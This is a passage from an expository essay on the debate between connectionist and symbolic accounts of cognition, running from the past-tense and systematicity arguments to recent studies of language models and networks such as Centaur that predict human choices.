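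The count is harsher than Rumelhart and McClelland's because it includes verbs for which the network also produced the correct form, such as "mailed". Rumelhart and McClelland had already argued that the strangest forms were mostly weak and that connections among the output units would probably filter them out. They also noted that Berko's children gave the regular form of an invented verb only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince answered that experiments of this kind underestimate children, and that children grow into adults who never hesitate over "soaked". That seems right, since the network still had trouble after it had finished its training. But this was one small network without hidden units, and later ones do much better.

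Pinker and Prince's last major objection concerned the training schedule. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80% just before the network began to make mistakes like "comed", and the jump caused the mistakes. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that children hear no such change, but suggested that children learn past tenses only for verbs they already know, and that their vocabulary suddenly expands. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of children's speech and found that regular verbs made up roughly half of each child's verbs at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. Children also say "foots" after first saying "feet", although irregular nouns are never in the majority.

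The most damaging objection was that the network reproduced children's errors only because its training included a sudden influx of regular verbs. The match with children had been the network's main achievement. In 1991 Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman partly answered the objection by training a network with hidden units on a fixed set of artificial verbs. The network still got individual verbs right, then wrong, then right again, because learning verbs that change in one way altered weights it also used for verbs that change in other ways. So a network can make such errors without a sudden influx of regular verbs, though this does not show that children make them for the same reason.

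### A rule and a memory

Pinker and Prince proposed that speakers memorise irregular forms such as "went" and produce regular forms with a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb. An irregular form retrieved from memory blocks the rule. A child who says "goed" has learned the rule but may not yet know that "went" is the past tense of "go".

The theory explains why irregular verbs come in families, such as "blow", "grow", "know" and "throw". Similar items are easier to memorise, so irregular verbs last longer in a language if they belong to a family or are very common. But resemblance does not determine whether a verb is irregular, since "flow" and "glow" are regular. Pinker and Prince also cite a study by Stan Kuczaj in which a child's age best predicted mastery of irregular forms, whereas the average length of the child's utterances best predicted mastery of regular ones. One would expect this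 if irregular forms depend on how often a child has heard them and regular ones on how much grammar the child has learned.

Another argument for the rule is that its parts apply throughout English. The choice among the three pronunciations of -ed also appears in "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed", which are not past tenses. The plural -s has a parallel set of three pronunciations (as in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses"), and so does the possessive. Speakers could learn this sound pattern once and use it everywhere. If each ending had a separate network, the networks would have to learn the pattern about eleven times in total. A single network trained on all the endings might avoid the repetition, but the 1986 network learned only the past tense.

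Pinker and Prince also dispute Smolensky's view that rules belong to the conscious rule interpreter and fluent speech to the intuitive processor. They reply that schools don't teach children the rule for pronouncing -ed, and that hardly anyone can state the principle behind "flied out". In the 1920s people began to say "broadcasted" because they felt that the verb came from a noun. They were following a general principle without reflecting on it. Purists, who did reflect, told them to say "broadcast" because it resembled "cast". People also extend irregular patterns to sound learned, as when they say "rhinoceri". Pinker and Prince conclude that people resemble the 1986 network most when they are thinking consciously about words.

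These examples show that Smolensky cannot treat every rule of grammar as something people learned from instructions. They are weaker evidence that speakers store the rules, because a speaker's judgements might fit a rule without the speaker storing it, just as a planet's orbit fits an equation. In a reply to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince said that they had never denied that a network could learn the past tense in principle, and that the question was how people do it.

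They had also weakened one argument on their own side. To show that the network's success did not depend on its being a network, they sketched a simple program that forms rules, strengthens each one whenever a verb fits it, and lets the rules compete. Because this program can also produce errors like "speaked", children's mistakes are poor evidence for either networks or rules.

### Judging invented verbs

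In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), McClelland and Patterson list three predictions on which the theories disagree. If the mind has a separate rule, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the ending should apply equally well to every verb regardless of its sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to disrupt only the rule. Connectionists predict the opposite in each case.

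Researchers can test the second prediction by inventing verbs and asking people how natural various past tenses sound. Nobody remembers a past tense for "spling", and people don't work one out from a rule they could state, so these ratings are intuitive judgements in the relevant sense.

*Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, a 1993 article by Sandeep Prasada and Pinker, reported such experiments. People readily accepted "splung" as the past tense of "spling", which resembles "string" and "cling", but not "nust" as the past tense of "nist". Resemblance did not seem to matter for the regular ending. People accepted "ploamphed", once the researchers allowed for how odd "ploamph" itself sounded, even though English has no similar verbs. The rule-plus-memory theory predicts both results, because it holds that irregular forms depend on resemblance to remembered verbs,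 while the regular rule applies regardless of resemblance.

The linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes challenged this result in 2003. They collected ratings of past tenses for invented verbs that sounded like ordinary English, and compared the ratings with the predictions of two computer models. Both models learned from existing English verbs but generalised in different ways.

The first model learns rules, much like the program that Pinker and Prince had sketched. From "tip" and "tipped" it learns to add a t sound after p. From "walk" and "walked" it learns to add the same sound after k. It then compares the two rules, keeps what p and k have in common, and forms a broader rule that covers similar consonants. "Pace" and "paced" broaden it further, to any consonant made without vibrating the vocal cords. Verbs like "sing" and "ring" yield rules for changing the vowel in the same way. The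 model keeps the narrow rules as well as the broad ones, and scores each rule by

number of verbs it gets right ÷ number of verbs it applies to

with a deduction when the number of verbs is small. A rule that is right for 8 verbs out of 10 therefore scores lower than one that is right for 800 out of 1,000. When a new verb arrives, the best rule that produces a given past tense determines how good that form should sound.

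The second model works by analogy and forms no rules. It compares the new verb with all its stored verbs and adds up the similarities for each kind of past tense. Suppose an invented verb has a total similarity of 1.8 to verbs that change their vowel to u, as "string" does, and 1.2 to regular verbs. The model then gives the vowel change a share of 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 1.2), or 60%.

The rule model and the analogy model differ mainly in what counts as similar. All the verbs that support a rule must share the feature the rule specifies, such as a certain final consonant. In the analogy model, verbs can count as similar to the new one for different reasons, one for its first sound, another for its vowel and a third for its ending.

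Albright and Hayes found that people's ratings of regular past-tense forms depended on how the verb sounded. English verbs that end in sounds like f, s or sh, such as "laugh" and "miss", are always regular, and people gave especially high ratings to the regular forms of invented verbs with these endings. This counts against a single rule that ignores how the verb sounds. But the rule learner matched the ratings better than the analogy model did, which suggests that people rely less on scattered resemblances between verbs than on a shared feature in a particular part of the word. The best account of the ratings therefore used many narrow rules of different strengths, rather than the one general rule that Pinker and Prince had defended.

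### Neural networks and the human ratings

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won the debate, but they had no doubt that the 1986 network had been influential. It had helped turn research away from abstract descriptions of what speakers know and towards the statistics of the language they hear.

Interest revived when Kirov and Cotterell tested their encoder-decoder network on Albright and Hayes's invented verbs and reported that it behaved much like people. In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained many copies of this network, which differed only in their random starting weights. The copies varied a good deal in how well they matched the human ratings. Even when the researchers averaged the copies' results, as one would for a group of people, the averages fitted the ratings less well than the 2003 rule learner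 did.

The German plural is a useful comparison because it has several common endings, none of which accounts for most nouns. In 2020 Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez asked German speakers for the plurals of invented nouns and gave the same nouns to encoder-decoder networks. The networks favoured the ending that speakers used most, but did not reproduce the variety in the speakers' answers. They could inflect words correctly, without the crude errors of 1986 such as "membled", but they still generalised differently from people.

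### Rules and analogy in a language model

Large language models learn by predicting ordinary text rather than from lists of word pairs, so their handling of new words is a by-product. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, examines whether one of these models generalises by rule or by analogy. A version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

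The researchers avoided the past tense because it is too regular. When nearly all similar words behave alike, a rule and an analogy predict the same form. The researchers instead studied -ity and -ness, which turn adjectives into nouns. Some adjectives take a predictable ending, such as those in -able, which usually take -ity ("availability"), and those in -ish, which take -ness ("selfishness"). Others vary, such as those in -ive ("productivity" but "effectiveness").

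They gave invented adjectives such as "friquish" and "cormasive" to GPT-J, an openly available language model from 2021, and recorded which ending it preferred. They also trained a rule learner and an analogy model, the two kinds Albright and Hayes had compared, on words from GPT-J's own training text. This is an advantage over experiments with people, because nobody can list all the words a person has heard.

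Both models matched GPT-J equally well on the predictable adjectives, but the analogy model was clearly better on the variable ones. GPT-J was also sensitive to how often individual words occurred in its training text, even where the ending was regular. Hofmann and colleagues take this as further evidence for analogy, since a rule that covers all adjectives in -ish should not depend on how common "selfish" is.

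People seem to generalise from a mental vocabulary in which each word counts once, however often they have heard it. GPT-J's preferences instead reflected every occurrence of a word in its training text, so very common words had more influence. A language model may therefore agree with people about "friquishness" on the basis of different evidence.

The result counts against the rule learner that the researchers tested, but excluding every possible set of rules is much harder. In Pinker and Prince's sketch, the first rule learned from "speak" and "spoke" applies only to verbs with p before the vowel and k after it, which is almost the same as storing the pair. A program with hundreds of such competing rules would treat a new word much as it treats the most similar words it has learned. An analogy model does the same without explicit rules. If the rules are narrow enough and the measure of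 similarity is well chosen, the two can make nearly identical predictions.

Rumelhart and McClelland saw the same ambiguity in their own network, which they wrote could be called either a single large rule for making past tenses or a store of memorised pairs. They thought neither description was quite right, because similar verbs blend together in the same weights. Ratings of invented words can show which resemblances matter and how much, and they have cast doubt on a single rule that ignores a verb's sound. But the ratings cannot show whether a speaker's brain stores the pattern as a rule. For a network such as GPT-J, researchers can also examine the weights and activations that produced the answer.

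## The argument that thought needs symbols

The issue of the journal *Cognition* that carried Pinker and Prince's reply also contained a more general attack on connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that no network could be a good model of thought unless it was running a system of symbols. Jerry Fodor was a philosopher, and Pylyshyn is the psychologist whose cup of coffee Smolensky borrowed. Their main argument concerns systematicity, the tendency of anyone who can think one thought to be able to think its rearrangements. It goes roughly like this:

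1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.
2. A theory of the mind must explain why thought is systematic. It is not enough for the theory to allow it.
3. The only known explanation is that thoughts are structures built out of symbols, and that mental processes respond to the structure.
4. So a network either lacks such symbols and fails as a theory of thought, or has them and is merely the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

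Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller can learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position, because they know that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, "loves" and another noun phrase, then "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are both sentences. Thoughts must have parts for the same reason. The same symbol for John occurs in both thoughts.

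Nothing similar connects two units in a network. A network could have a unit for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John". They argue that spreading each thought over many units makes no difference, because a pattern can cover many units without having parts that mean anything by themselves. Giving the units meanings does not help either. "Has a handle" may be true of every cup, but it is not part of the concept of a cup in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

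The argument does not require the mind to store rules. A symbolic machine can have its whole program wired in and store only the symbols the program works on. Fodor and Pylyshyn regard it as an open question which rules, if any, the mind stores. One could therefore accept their whole argument and still hold that intuitive judgement involves no explicit rules.

### How systematic is thought?

Fodor and Pylyshyn think the first premise is obvious for people and very likely for animals. They would be surprised to find a creature that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. They call this a bet and offer no experiments. They allow for exceptions such as idioms, since knowing what "kicked the bucket" means doesn't help someone understand "kicked over the bucket". There is some evidence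 for the premise in people. *Systematicity*, published later, reports psychological data that strongly support generalisation from structure alone, and simulations in which two widely used kinds of network generalised less well than the human subjects.

Connectionists reply that people are less systematic than this. According to the 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, adults who have just learned something new may give the systematic answer only 70–90% of the time. Its author once taught people a little group theory, a branch of algebra, through worked examples. Almost none of them could then reliably tell which general statements about it were true.

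The premise concerns the thoughts a person is able to have, so these findings don't quite contradict it. Someone who gets an algebra question wrong can still think the right answer. But intuitive judgement is about getting things right, and people's success often depends on the particular arrangement. Chase and Simon's chess master lost his advantage when the experimenters scattered the same pieces at random. His skill was not systematic, although his thoughts were as systematic as anyone else's, since he could still think about any piece on the scrambled board.

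Fodor and Pylyshyn include skills of this kind, such as riding a bicycle and knowing what one's friends look like, in a list of reasons people give for liking networks. Chater and Oaksford (1990) noticed in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that they answer most of the list but not that item. Fodor and Pylyshyn also suggest that networks might be good at whatever mental processes amount to statistical inference, though they doubt that there are many. So even if their argument is sound for reasoning and language, it leaves open the possibility that a chess master's judgement at a glance comes from a network without symbols.

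### Binding names to roles

The third premise, that only structured symbols explain systematicity, is a challenge to find another explanation. Some connectionists had suggested representing "John loves Mary" by three units, for John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then switch on exactly the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". One could add units for being the lover of Mary, being the hater of Sally, and so on, but the network would soon need about as many units as there are sentences, and the psychologist George Miller once estimated that there are roughly as many twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe.

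They also object to Smolensky's idea that the pattern for a concept varies with its context. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something a little different in each premise, the conclusion would not follow. This is a good objection to letting everything vary, but it leaves open whether the variation could be small enough for such inferences to work nearly always.

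Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) showed how a network can keep track of who does what. The method gives each role its own pattern of activation and multiplies it by the pattern for whoever fills the role.

Suppose three units describe a person: one for male, one for female and one for human. John's pattern is (1, 0, 1) and Mary's is (0, 1, 1). Adding them gives (1, 1, 2) no matter who loves whom. Now let the role of lover have the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each of John's three numbers by each of the lover role's two numbers gives a pattern across six units that represents John as the lover. Doing the same for Mary and the role of loved, then adding the two results, gives a pattern for "John loves Mary".

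| Units | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Female | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Human | 1.4, 0.2 | 1.4, 0.2 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns over the same six units. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", multiply each pair of numbers by (0.6, 0.8) and add:

- Male: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1
- Female: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0
- Human: 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1

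The result is (1, 0, 1), which is John. Multiplying by (0.8, −0.6) instead gives (0, 1, 1), which is Mary.

The recovery is exact because multiplying the two role patterns together in this way gives 0, since they are at right angles, and multiplying each by itself gives 1. Penn, in *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a set of slides on Smolensky's paper, notes that it is also enough if no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the others. The network then learns to recover the names by the Widrow-Hoff method, also called the delta rule. To keep John and Mary apart from Bill and Sally, one can bind each whole clause to a further role, such as "first clause", but every extra level multiplies the number of units again.

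### Permitting and guaranteeing

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in the same year, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, that John is not really present in the six numbers. In their view, the word "John" is on the page whenever someone writes "John loves Mary", whereas a mathematician can only work John out from a tensor product, and something that is not there cannot cause anything. This argument seems hasty, because recovering John needs only connections with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so another part of the network can do it and respond to the result.

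Their other objection goes back to the second premise. Smolensky can build a network that represents "Mary loves John" whenever it represents "John loves Mary". But he could also build one that represents the first thought and not the second, or that pairs the first with something unrelated, so his theory doesn't guarantee that minds are systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated this move in 1988, when they wrote that a connectionist can decide to build only systematic networks but must then explain how nature manages to do the same.

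Philosophers did not agree on whether anyone had met the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) mentions several candidates, including Smolensky's, and says it is generally unclear whether they succeed. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin restates the challenge as a dilemma in which connectionists either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing the symbolic theory.

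But symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A grammar made entirely of symbols and rules could have one class of noun phrases for subjects and another for objects, and list "John" only in the first. Its speakers could say "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn cite Pinker's evidence that children never treat subjects and objects so differently, but this is a discovery about children that doesn't follow from the claim that they think in symbols. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa developed similar objections in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003).

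Both theories therefore need something extra to rule out unsystematic minds, and learning is an obvious candidate. A child hears the same names before and after thousands of verbs, and a learner that finds the simplest way to handle them all will probably treat a name the same way in both positions. On this view, an unsystematic mind is possible but very unlikely to develop. We never meet such minds, but we would expect that whether they were impossible or just extremely rare.

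### Does the hardware matter?

Chater and Oaksford, then at the University of Edinburgh, thought that several networks could already represent structure. They were willing to call connectionism a theory of how the brain implements symbols, but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They saw the real dispute as whether one can describe thinking completely without mentioning what carries it out.

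Chater and Oaksford's simplest example is a method of adding two numbers by repeatedly moving 1 from the second to the first until the second is 0. The method is mathematically correct, but it needs a million rounds to add a million and a million, and most people know the answer in under a second. Neurons take at least several milliseconds to fire, so a common estimate is that a process lasting less than a second has time for about 100 steps in sequence. Fodor and Pylyshyn had dismissed this estimate, partly because nobody is certain that neuron firings are the right thing to count. Chater and Oaksford answer that the limit would exclude many methods even if it were ten or a hundred times higher.

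Their other example is closer to intuitive judgement. If you see Fred walk past your window at nine, you infer that he is going to buy his morning paper. You would not infer it on Christmas Day, or if someone was mugging him, or if he was already reading *The Times*. A system of stored rules has the same problem as the expert systems, because the list of exceptions is endless. Replacing the list with a general category such as "distracting situations" doesn't help much, because a road accident might distract Fred from buying a paper but not from going to work.

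A network with distributed representations can make some of these default assumptions without anyone writing a rule for them or specifying how similar two things must be. Suppose it learns that chimpanzees like onions. The pattern for gorillas overlaps with the pattern for chimpanzees, so the same weight changes make the network predict that gorillas like onions too. Later training can still correct that prediction.

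This is a real advantage, but it is a large step from onions to Fred. Fred's case depends on which facts are relevant to buying a paper, and overlap between patterns is only part of what makes them relevant. Chater and Oaksford admitted that such networks were at an early stage, but they had found a weak point in the dilemma. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the flexibility and noise tolerance of human judgement by how the symbols interact with the properties of the hardware. If the hardware explains those features, it is hard to call it irrelevant to psychology.

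### Copying what it has never seen

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a related argument that is easier to test. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he describes a network that learns to copy binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. The training examples are all even numbers, so the last digit is always 0. When the network receives 1111, it outputs 1110. People who see the same examples usually answer 1111.

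The network fails because the delta rule does not change a weight when its input is 0. The last input was 0 in every training example, so training never changed the weights leading out of it, including the one that would have to carry a final 1. Adding hidden units does not help, because backpropagation also leaves a weight unchanged when its input is 0.

Marcus concluded that people use variables, which are placeholders, like the x in "the output is x", that can stand for any value, even one the person has never seen. Pinker and Prince had made much the same complaint, that the past-tense network had no symbol for "any stem". The examples fit "copy the number but end it with 0" equally well, so they do not prove that 1111 is correct. But Marcus argued that people prefer "the output is x", and that this kind of network can't reach that generalisation.

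In 1999 Marcus and his colleagues had reported that even infants seem to generalise in this way. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to strings such as "ga ti ga", in which the first syllable returns at the end. They then heard strings of entirely new syllables and paid more attention to those with a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to those with the same pattern, such as "wo fe wo". Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman answered with a network that could distinguish the patterns after they trained it to indicate whether each syllable matched the one before. Marcus objected that the researchers had themselves applied a rule about sameness to produce the corrections used in training.

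His argument is sound for networks that have separate weights for every digit. A network that uses the same weights for each digit can copy a final 1, because it has learned about 1s in other places. Today's language models share weights across all the positions in a text, so their designers have partly built in something like a variable. But sharing weights only makes the positions interchangeable, and the network must still learn to copy.

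### Practising systematicity

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed in 2018 that networks trained in the ordinary way could do badly on new commands. Their networks learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions. When the training included "jump" only by itself, the networks got about 1% of longer commands containing it right.

Five years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni kept a standard type of network but changed its training. They trained it on 100,000 tiny invented languages instead of one. For each language, it received a few examples and had to interpret new phrases. In one such language, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means that the preceding item occurs three times, so "dax fep" means three red circles. After seeing 14 examples of a language like this, 25 adults gave the systematic answer about 81%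 of the time. The network did so about 82% of the time. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving exactly one circle for every word, though Lake and Baroni had deliberately included mistakes of this sort in the training.

On other standard tests, the network handled new words in familiar constructions almost perfectly, but it failed completely when the sentence structures were new or the outputs were longer than any in its training. Tim Woydt and colleagues argued in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) that such networks succeed only on a very narrow version of the task, and that nobody had yet trained one to be systematic in the way people are.

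Fodor could have added, correctly, that the same network is quite unsystematic after different practice, as in the 2018 result. But this also supports the idea that systematicity comes from learning, because the practice made the difference and the researchers added no symbols to the design. It doesn't settle whether children get enough practice of the right kind. They constantly meet new words and have to combine them at once, but they don't practise on 100,000 languages.

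### Variables inside a language model

If a trained network behaves systematically, it might have developed symbols of its own. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang and colleagues looked for such symbols in the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, using the patterns from Marcus's infant study. They gave the model two examples of a pattern such as ABA, made from arbitrary words and word fragments, and had it complete a third made from different ones. It was right about 95% of the time.

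The researchers focused on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and found three groups that work in sequence. Heads in the early layers mark each item by its place in the pattern, as an A or a B, largely regardless of which word it is. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next. Heads in later layers then look up which word fills that place in the current example. To check that the early heads mattered, the researchers took two prompts in which the same words had swapped places and copied the early heads' outputs from one into the other. The model's answer to the second prompt changed as if its words had been swapped.

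Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning in neural networks depends on symbolic mechanisms that emerge during training, and a follower of Fodor could say this confirms the second half of the dilemma. A connectionist could reply that nobody designed the variables, and that they are patterns of activation which may work only approximately. The experiment does not settle which description is better. It used words that were arbitrary but not new to the model, so it is not quite the test that Marcus set. Swapping activations shows that the heads affect the answer, but not that they account for all of it. If they did account for all of it, and the description in terms of As and Bs were exact, the result would count against Smolensky's hypothesis 8c, at least for this judgement.

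*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026) defends the connectionist side on different grounds. Its author thinks that people are not naturally good at logic, and that written symbols help by breaking a hard problem into steps simple enough to see at a glance. With practice we learn to do some of this in our heads. The essay gives the example of mathematics competitions, where a Google DeepMind system that had to reason in a formal language reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and one that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold a year later. This suggests that a network need not do all its reasoning in a strict symbolic system, but we learn little from it about what happens inside the network. The system that reached gold might still rely on attention heads like those in Llama.

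### Learning what "wudsy" means

In a 2026 study in the *Journal of Memory and Language*, researchers at Brown University compared people and language models on a task that psychologists have long used to study logical rules. The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* describes the design. Participants saw small sets of objects that differed in colour, size and shape, guessed which ones were "wudsy", and found out whether they were right. The hidden rule could be as simple as "blue objects" or as complicated as "the same shape as the yellow object". The models read the objects as text, such as "red square", and received similar feedback.

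Until then, the best account of how people do this was a symbolic program that starts with a stock of logical terms, combines them into candidate rules, and uses probability to choose among them. On rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", the language models did about as well as people. In the last quarter of the trials, people were right 93.2% of the time, GPT-4 90.8%, and Gemma-7B, a much smaller open model, 96.9%. The models did worse on rules that relate objects to one another.

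The researchers also asked GPT-4 to state its rule before it classified each set. For the simpler rules, 96.3% of its answers fitted the rule it had just given. But it recovered a rule equivalent to the true one only 44.1% of the time, against 82.4% for the symbolic program. When a rule needed a word like "every" or "the same as", GPT-4 tended to produce a long chain of "and" and "or" instead. Finally, the researchers trained Gemma-7B further on some of the human answers. On new lists of objects, the model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's responses, significantly more than the symbolic program, and it made mistakes at much the same points as people did.

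The researchers conclude that language models fit human behaviour at least as well as the symbolic program and are probably not just running a version of it. The models infer different rules from the program, which supports this conclusion. It is less clear that the models work internally as people do. According to The Debrief, the researchers warn that a model may score well by exploiting associations with the particular words in the task. The closest match also came from a model trained on human answers. Such training helps a model predict people's answers, but it makes the match weaker evidence about how people think. The study does undermine the assumption that only a system with ready-made logical symbols could learn logical rules at a human level.

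### A bit of both

Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that the two sides have disagreed for so long because each is right about part of language. Grammar is often all-or-nothing. For example, "a student is crossing the street" is correct and "a student are" is not. Word meaning is vague, and no rule determines when to use "fast" rather than "swift". Many cases fall in between. Speakers can say that a group of students "is" or "are" crossing the street, because the noun is singular but the group has many members.

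A network can handle both because of how its units respond. In one common type, a small change in the input makes a small change in the activation when the input is near zero. When the input is strongly positive or negative, the unit is almost fully on or off, like a switch. Training can therefore push different parts of a network towards either kind of behaviour. Boleda reviews studies of trained language models and concludes that they use both, with the more switch-like behaviour mainly in grammar. In one survey she cites, about 90% of the attention heads in a small model responded to several unrelated things, while the other 10% each had a single function.

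She counts a model as "near-symbolic" when a small part of it has a causal role in handling one particular piece of language, and she admits that this definition is fuzzy. It is also much weaker than what Fodor and Pylyshyn required. A group of units that handles only the past tense meets her definition even if it doesn't combine with other groups to form larger structures, the way "John" combines with other words in "John loves Mary". Yang's attention heads come closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement, because they put different words into the same place in a pattern and retrieve them later.

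## Networks trained to predict human choices

Researchers can train a network to imitate human judgement by using people's judgements as the training data, as the Brown researchers did when they trained Gemma-7B on people's guesses about "wudsy" objects. With enough data, such a network may predict people better than any theory psychologists have written down. But its weights are about as hard to understand as the human mind, so psychologists disagree about what they can learn from its success.

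### An old objection

In 1991, the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a network that reads words aloud as people do is not yet a theory of reading, because its builders may be unable to say which of its features matter. He suggested using networks as biologists use laboratory animals, as simpler systems to study in order to develop a theory.

In 1998, Christopher Green went further, concluding that networks could be serious theories of thought only as literal models of the brain, built entirely from principles known to hold for neurons. The terms of an ordinary theory stand for something, as those of Ohm's law stand for voltage, current and resistance. A connectionist model may contain hundreds of units and thousands of connections, many of them optional, and Green complained that they did not correspond to anything in the way that the variables and rules of older computer models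 did.

Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied to Green that a network is a tool scientists use to develop and test their theories, not the theory itself. Goldsmith argued that the important terms in a connectionist theory describe how a whole network behaves, so it doesn't matter if single units don't represent anything.

One of Goldsmith's examples concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. A patient may misread "cat" as "cot", which looks similar, or as "dog", which has a related meaning. An earlier network had produced both kinds of error when researchers damaged it. David Plaut and Tim Shallice varied the number of units, the connections and the training method, but the pattern of errors barely changed. Every version had learned to settle into a stable pattern of activation for each familiar meaning. Damage can make the network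 settle into a neighbouring pattern instead, which explains the errors without referring to any particular unit.

This answers Green well, but it also supports McCloskey, because the explanation came from comparing many versions of the network. The success of the original network would not have provided it.

### Theories of gambling

Many people prefer 3 points for certain to an 80% chance of 4 points, even though the gamble is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points on average. Expected utility theory explains this by assuming that each extra point matters less than the one before. If the usefulness of a sum grows with its square root, the gamble is worth 0.8 × √4 = 1.6 and the certain option √3, or about 1.73. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, adds that people distort probabilities, for example by treating 80% as if it were lower.

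In a 2021 study in *Science*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used networks to look for a better theory of human choice. They collected people's choices for about 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment had used, and trained networks with different amounts of theory built in.

| What the researchers built in | What the network had to learn |
|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | How useful each sum is |
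| Prospect theory | How useful each sum is and how people distort probabilities |
| Each gamble has its own value | Any way of calculating that value |
| No theory | Any way of choosing between the two gambles |

A built-in theory helps when data are scarce, because the network has less to learn. With the full dataset, the network without a built-in theory predicted people's choices best. It was the only network in which a gamble's value could depend on the alternative, so its success suggested that people's valuations also depend on the alternative.

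Peterson and colleagues then looked for an explicit theory that could do the same. In their best candidate, people behave as if they had two ways of valuing sums and two ways of distorting probabilities, and the pair of gambles determines which ones they use. This theory predicted choices nearly as well as the unrestricted network. The network was useful mainly because it showed how much of people's behaviour was predictable, and therefore how much the older theories missed. McCloskey could accept this use of a network, since the explanation comes from the theory the researchers wrote down afterwards.

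### Centaur

The gambling data later became part of Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) used this collection to build Centaur, a single network meant to predict what people will do in any experiment that can be described in words.

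The researchers first rewrote every experiment as English text. A typical passage contains instructions to choose between two slot machines, followed by a list of the participant's choices and the points each one won. The researchers then took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it further, a process called fine-tuning. They kept the original weights fixed and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the original number. Training adjusted only the new weights, and only to improve the prediction of the participants' choices, not of the surrounding text.

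The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. They also tried Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training:

- In one game, participants pick a spaceship, land on one of two planets and ask an alien for treasure. Psych-101 included this version, but not another version with magic carpets.
- A game called Maggie's farm adds a third option to a game that had only two in the training data.
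- A set of logic problems came from an admission test for law schools. The researchers had deliberately left all experiments on logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

The score depends on the probability a model gave to what each person actually did. The table shows this score as an average probability (strictly, a geometric mean). The last column gives the result for models that psychologists designed for particular types of experiment.

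| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Maggie's farm | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available. It also did well on measures it was not trained on. People generally take longer when they are less certain what to do, and in a regression, Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models' uncertainty. When Centaur played a slot machine game by itself, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8.

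These are impressive results for one network, but the size of Centaur's advantage depends partly on the models it was compared with. The specialised models used the same settings for every participant, while Centaur could adapt its predictions to each person based on everything they had done so far. On Maggie's farm, the comparison model had been fitted to the two-option game, and its 38% accuracy was little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

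### From a prediction to a formula

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory, much as Peterson and colleagues had used their unrestricted network. They chose an experiment like the stock experiment, in which four experts of different validity rate two products. They prompted DeepSeek-R1, a language model that generates reasoning in text before it answers, to explain the participants' choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the best expert.

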